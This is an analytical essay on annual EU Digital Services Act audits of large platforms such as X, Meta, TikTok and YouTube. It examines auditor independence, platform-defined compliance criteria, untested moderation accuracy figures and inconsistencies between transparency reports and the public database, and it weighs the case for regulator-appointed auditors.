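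### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to this group in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 37 requires each company that runs one of these services to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether it complies, and the company must publish the report.

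Companies audited under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) choose and pay their own auditors. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, counts 19 audits in the first round, published in 2024. Three large accounting firms (EY, KPMG and Deloitte) carried out 17 of them. The DSA requires companies to give auditors all relevant data, which is meant to offset the auditors' dependence on the companies. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that the auditors made little use of their right to this data.

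### The platform's own definitions

Many duties in the Act use words such as "timely" or "diligent", and an auditor can't test these duties until somebody defines the words. EY agreed in its contract with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, not to give legal interpretations, and its audit report left Meta to define ambiguous terms. The Act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook defines "frequently" as at least seven infringements in a year, and the penalty is a 24-hour block.

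BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, which covers August 2024 to June 2025, also uses the platform's definitions. The Act requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", and the report defines this as following X's policies. BDO concluded that X complied. The two steps it listed for checking this were asking X and reading X's published rules, and neither involved looking at a moderation decision.

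A platform's definition can also hide a fault from the auditor. The Act gives users the right to recommendations not based on profiling. Campaign groups complained that this option did not stay switched on at Facebook and Instagram, but EY did not raise the problem. Holznagel says this was because EY never worked out what the duty required.

The Commission's rules are partly responsible, because they let auditors base their criteria on information that includes the provider's benchmarks. Holznagel argues that auditors should use this information only to decide how to measure something, not what the law means. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, did more under the same rules. It applied readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language, and it disclosed the benchmark.

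### What the auditors tested

The Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. BDO quoted this requirement and listed eleven steps for checking X's transparency report against the relevant article. None of the steps mentioned accuracy or error rates, but BDO concluded that X complied with the article. EY said its YouTube audit gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn, respectively.

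Some auditors noticed when accuracy figures were missing. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts three negative conclusions and seven with comments on the provision that requires, among other things, accuracy figures for each EU language. But checking that a platform has published a figure is much easier than checking that the figure is right.

Most other checks of moderation concerned procedure. In one test of Facebook, EY inspected a single report of illegal content and confirmed that the sender got a receipt. Holznagel would have liked auditors to send many such reports and track the platform's responses, as happened under an earlier German law. In the second round, 43% of conclusions on the duty to notify people of decisions and tell them how to object were negative. These notices matter to users, but a platform could send every one on time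 and still remove the wrong posts.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how first-round auditors tested the same duties on four platforms. It covers recommendations and advertising, not the classifiers that remove posts.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to find | Could not get enough evidence about changes to the system over the whole period |
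| Protect minors, including from profiled advertising | Said it had validated how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users state | Did not assess age detection, because of a Commission investigation |
| Do not target advertising using sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could choose only permitted options | Relied on contracts that made others responsible for the data | Checked that the system blocked forbidden keywords |

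TikTok's auditors admitted gaps in their evidence and reached negative conclusions, while YouTube's reached positive ones without publishing supporting statistics. A platform may therefore get a worse result because its auditor is more candid. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although people use the two platforms differently. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

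They found no measurement of how strongly a user's settings affected later recommendations, and no testing of how the systems behaved over time. The auditors also relied on information from the platforms, and that information can be wrong. Earlier research found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

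Solarova and colleagues suggest testing platforms with simulated users. For example, an auditor could create accounts for people aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 with the same interests, run them for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and count the personalised advertisements. This would give the auditor evidence that the platform did not supply. However, Solarova and colleagues would conclude that a platform profiles minors unless minors see significantly fewer personalised advertisements than adults. A test with few accounts would often find no significant difference even on a platform that complied. The auditor would need to set a tolerance and create enough accounts to detect a difference of that size.

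### Two rounds of opinions

Auditors rate compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative. One negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. The figures below come from KPMG, which carries out some of the audits and so has an interest in how they look.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
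| Overall opinion positive with comments, or no opinion | 3 | 3 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The percentages for individual duties exclude any duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG describes the change as a steady improvement. Platforms may well have complied better, but four were new to the second round and two others had changed auditors. Auditors may also have become more lenient.

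The overall opinions are even harder to interpret. BDO did not rate X negatively on any duty in the second round, but still gave it a negative overall opinion because the auditor could not judge ten duties that the Commission was investigating. Auditors of Facebook and Instagram had the same difficulty and gave no overall opinion.

### How X changed auditors

In December 2023, the Commission opened an investigation of X that examined, among other things, how X assessed and reduced systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, advises auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on a duty under investigation, because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. EY skipped 14 duties for this reason in its first audit of Facebook, including several on content moderation, and KPMG skipped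 six for TikTok. Holznagel finds no basis for this practice in Article 37 and points out that, according to EY, Meta had cooperated fully.

FTI Consulting did reach conclusions on the duties X was being investigated over, and was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but never produced the assessment. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had considered how this might reduce harm but not how it might cause it.

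X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO for the second round. Albert reports no explanation from X for the change, and in its management statement in the new audit report, X says only that it engaged BDO. BDO reached no conclusion on the two provisions where FTI had reached a negative one.

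This sequence does not prove that X wanted a more lenient auditor, since AliExpress also changed auditors and some other EU audit rules require companies to change them periodically. But X could have predicted BDO's silence from the coalition's guidance. Whatever X's motive, other auditors can see that a firm lost a client after criticising it.

BDO's audit of X also shows how a provider can shape the evidence. For 14 duties, X reported that no relevant event had occurred in ten months, and BDO checked only whether X had suitable procedures. The 14 included the duties on suspending users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. An auditor that gathered its own evidence could have sampled accounts and looked for repeat offenders.

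### What TikTok's 97.6% leaves out

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the accuracy figures that eight platforms published for the second half of 2025. TikTok reported that its automated moderation had a precision (the share of actions that were right) of 97.6%, a recall (the share of violations caught) of 93.8% and an accuracy of 91.8%.

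High precision can still leave many errors. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in that half-year. If automated systems removed 93.8% of these and 2.4% of their decisions were wrong, they wrongly removed about 2.5 million pieces.

Mobile Marketing Reads reports that 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions were "later confirmed as accurate", but not who confirmed them or how. The figure depends on how TikTok decided which removals were correct. Suppose a platform counts a removal as wrong only if the user appeals and wins. If 96 of 1,000 removals are wrong, but only 24 of the affected users appeal and win, the platform would report a precision of 97.6% when the true figure is 90.4%. If the platform's own moderators instead reviewed a random sample, they would find more of these errors, but they might misapply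 the rules in the same way as the classifier.

Precision also leaves out violations the classifier misses. Recall is supposed to cover them, but TikTok's recall figure equals the share of violating content that automated systems handled, as given by Mobile Marketing Reads. TikTok may therefore have counted only the violations it eventually found. If it found 1,000 violations, 938 of them automatically, and missed another 1,000 altogether, its true recall would be 47%.

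The three published figures support this reading. If they all describe the same cases, every 1,000 cases must have divided roughly like this:

| | Automated action | No automated action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules | 904 | 60 | 964 |
| Did not break the rules | 22 | 14 | 36 |

Precision is 904 out of 926, recall is 904 out of 964, and accuracy is 918 out of 1,000. About 96% of the cases broke the rules, which would be implausible in a random sample of all TikTok posts. The figures probably describe content that TikTok had already singled out.

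Facebook reported a recall of only 52%, with a precision of 96% and an accuracy of 100%. Even allowing for rounding, these figures are consistent only if no more than about 1% of the cases broke the rules. Facebook therefore seems to have included ordinary posts, which makes its recall a harder test than TikTok's. An auditor could compare the two platforms fairly by having independent reviewers label random samples of the removed and the remaining posts.

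### Checking disclosures against one another

Outsiders usually cannot draw such samples, but they can check whether a platform's disclosures agree with each other. The Act requires platforms to publish totals in transparency reports and to send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) checked Instagram's disclosures in three ways.

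An internal check compares figures within one report. Instagram's first report gave a total of 76.3 million removals, but the named categories added up to only 4.9 million. Much of the rest may have been spam, which became a separate category in the next report and made up 80% of that report's removals.

Outsiders can check a platform's figures by comparing its different disclosures about the same events. Instagram's third report listed 18.0 million account terminations, while the database contained 12.6 million. For the fourth report, the database had the higher figure, 23.7 million against 18.5 million in the report. Cases missing from the database therefore cannot alone explain the mismatches. Instagram used different terms in the two places, "terminations" and "restrictions", and may have counted different things.

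A historical check compares one period with another. Instagram's reported removals fell from 76.3 million to 6.8 million over four reports, and Sekwenz and colleagues found no explanation. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, compared with 91.8% for the second half. The EU had introduced a common reporting template in between, so the apparent fall may come from a new way of calculating accuracy.

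The template was supposed to make such comparisons easier. Trujillo and colleagues used the first reports that followed it and 630 million statements from the database to compare how often platforms said they had enforced their terms on their own initiative.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
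| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The two sources were also inconsistent about automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its database entries as involving no automation, yet recorded making the decisions on the day users posted the content. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible.

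X has sent the database only statements about illegal content since it opened, so the gap that researchers found using public data existed during the period that BDO audited. BDO, the paid auditor, still gave X a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on the duty to submit its statements.

Checking a platform's report against the database is also limited, because the platform supplies the information in both. If TikTok wrongly removed 2.5 million posts and recorded them all as violations, the two could still agree perfectly. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the decisions were right, though a mismatch gives an auditor reason to ask for the underlying records.

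### Company-paid or regulator-appointed auditors

Company-paid auditors have some practical advantages. Large accounting firms can staff dozens of audits a year, and the platforms pay for them. The number of negative opinions shows that the firms have also been willing to report failures. Wikipedia had no negative ratings in the first round and the highest share of any platform in the second, with the same auditor. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rejected Pornhub's arguments against site-wide age checks and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

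However, many of these failures concern late notices and missing documents, which are easier to prove than a high error rate. The incentive to be lenient is strongest where the auditor has to use judgement, as FTI did on systemic risk. Solarova and colleagues consider state-funded audit bodies and rotation between audit firms to be overlooked alternatives. Rotation would make changing auditors routine, so auditors would have less reason to fear being replaced, but if the platform still picked the next firm, it could choose a lenient one.

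A regulator could appoint the auditors and charge the platforms for them. Platforms would then pay for an auditor they couldn't dismiss, which would have prevented X from replacing FTI. But the Commission also investigates and fines platforms. If it picked the auditors, platforms could argue that the auditors were under pressure to support its cases. A separate body with fixed-term appointments would reduce that problem, though it would still need enough specialists.

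Changing who appoints the auditor would not be enough. A state-appointed auditor who defined "diligent" as following X's policies, and accepted X's word that nothing relevant had happened, would have reached much the same conclusions as BDO. The Commission could improve the criteria and the evidence sooner by telling auditors to interpret the law themselves, to stop skipping duties under investigation, and to test random samples of moderation decisions. It could also require a new auditor to respond to the previous one's negative findings. Having a regulator appoint the auditor would then matter most for judgements that no rule can settle in advance.

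The European Commission began an evaluation of the Digital Services Act on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027. Its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists several provisions the evaluation will cover, including complaint handling and codes of conduct, but does not mention the audits.
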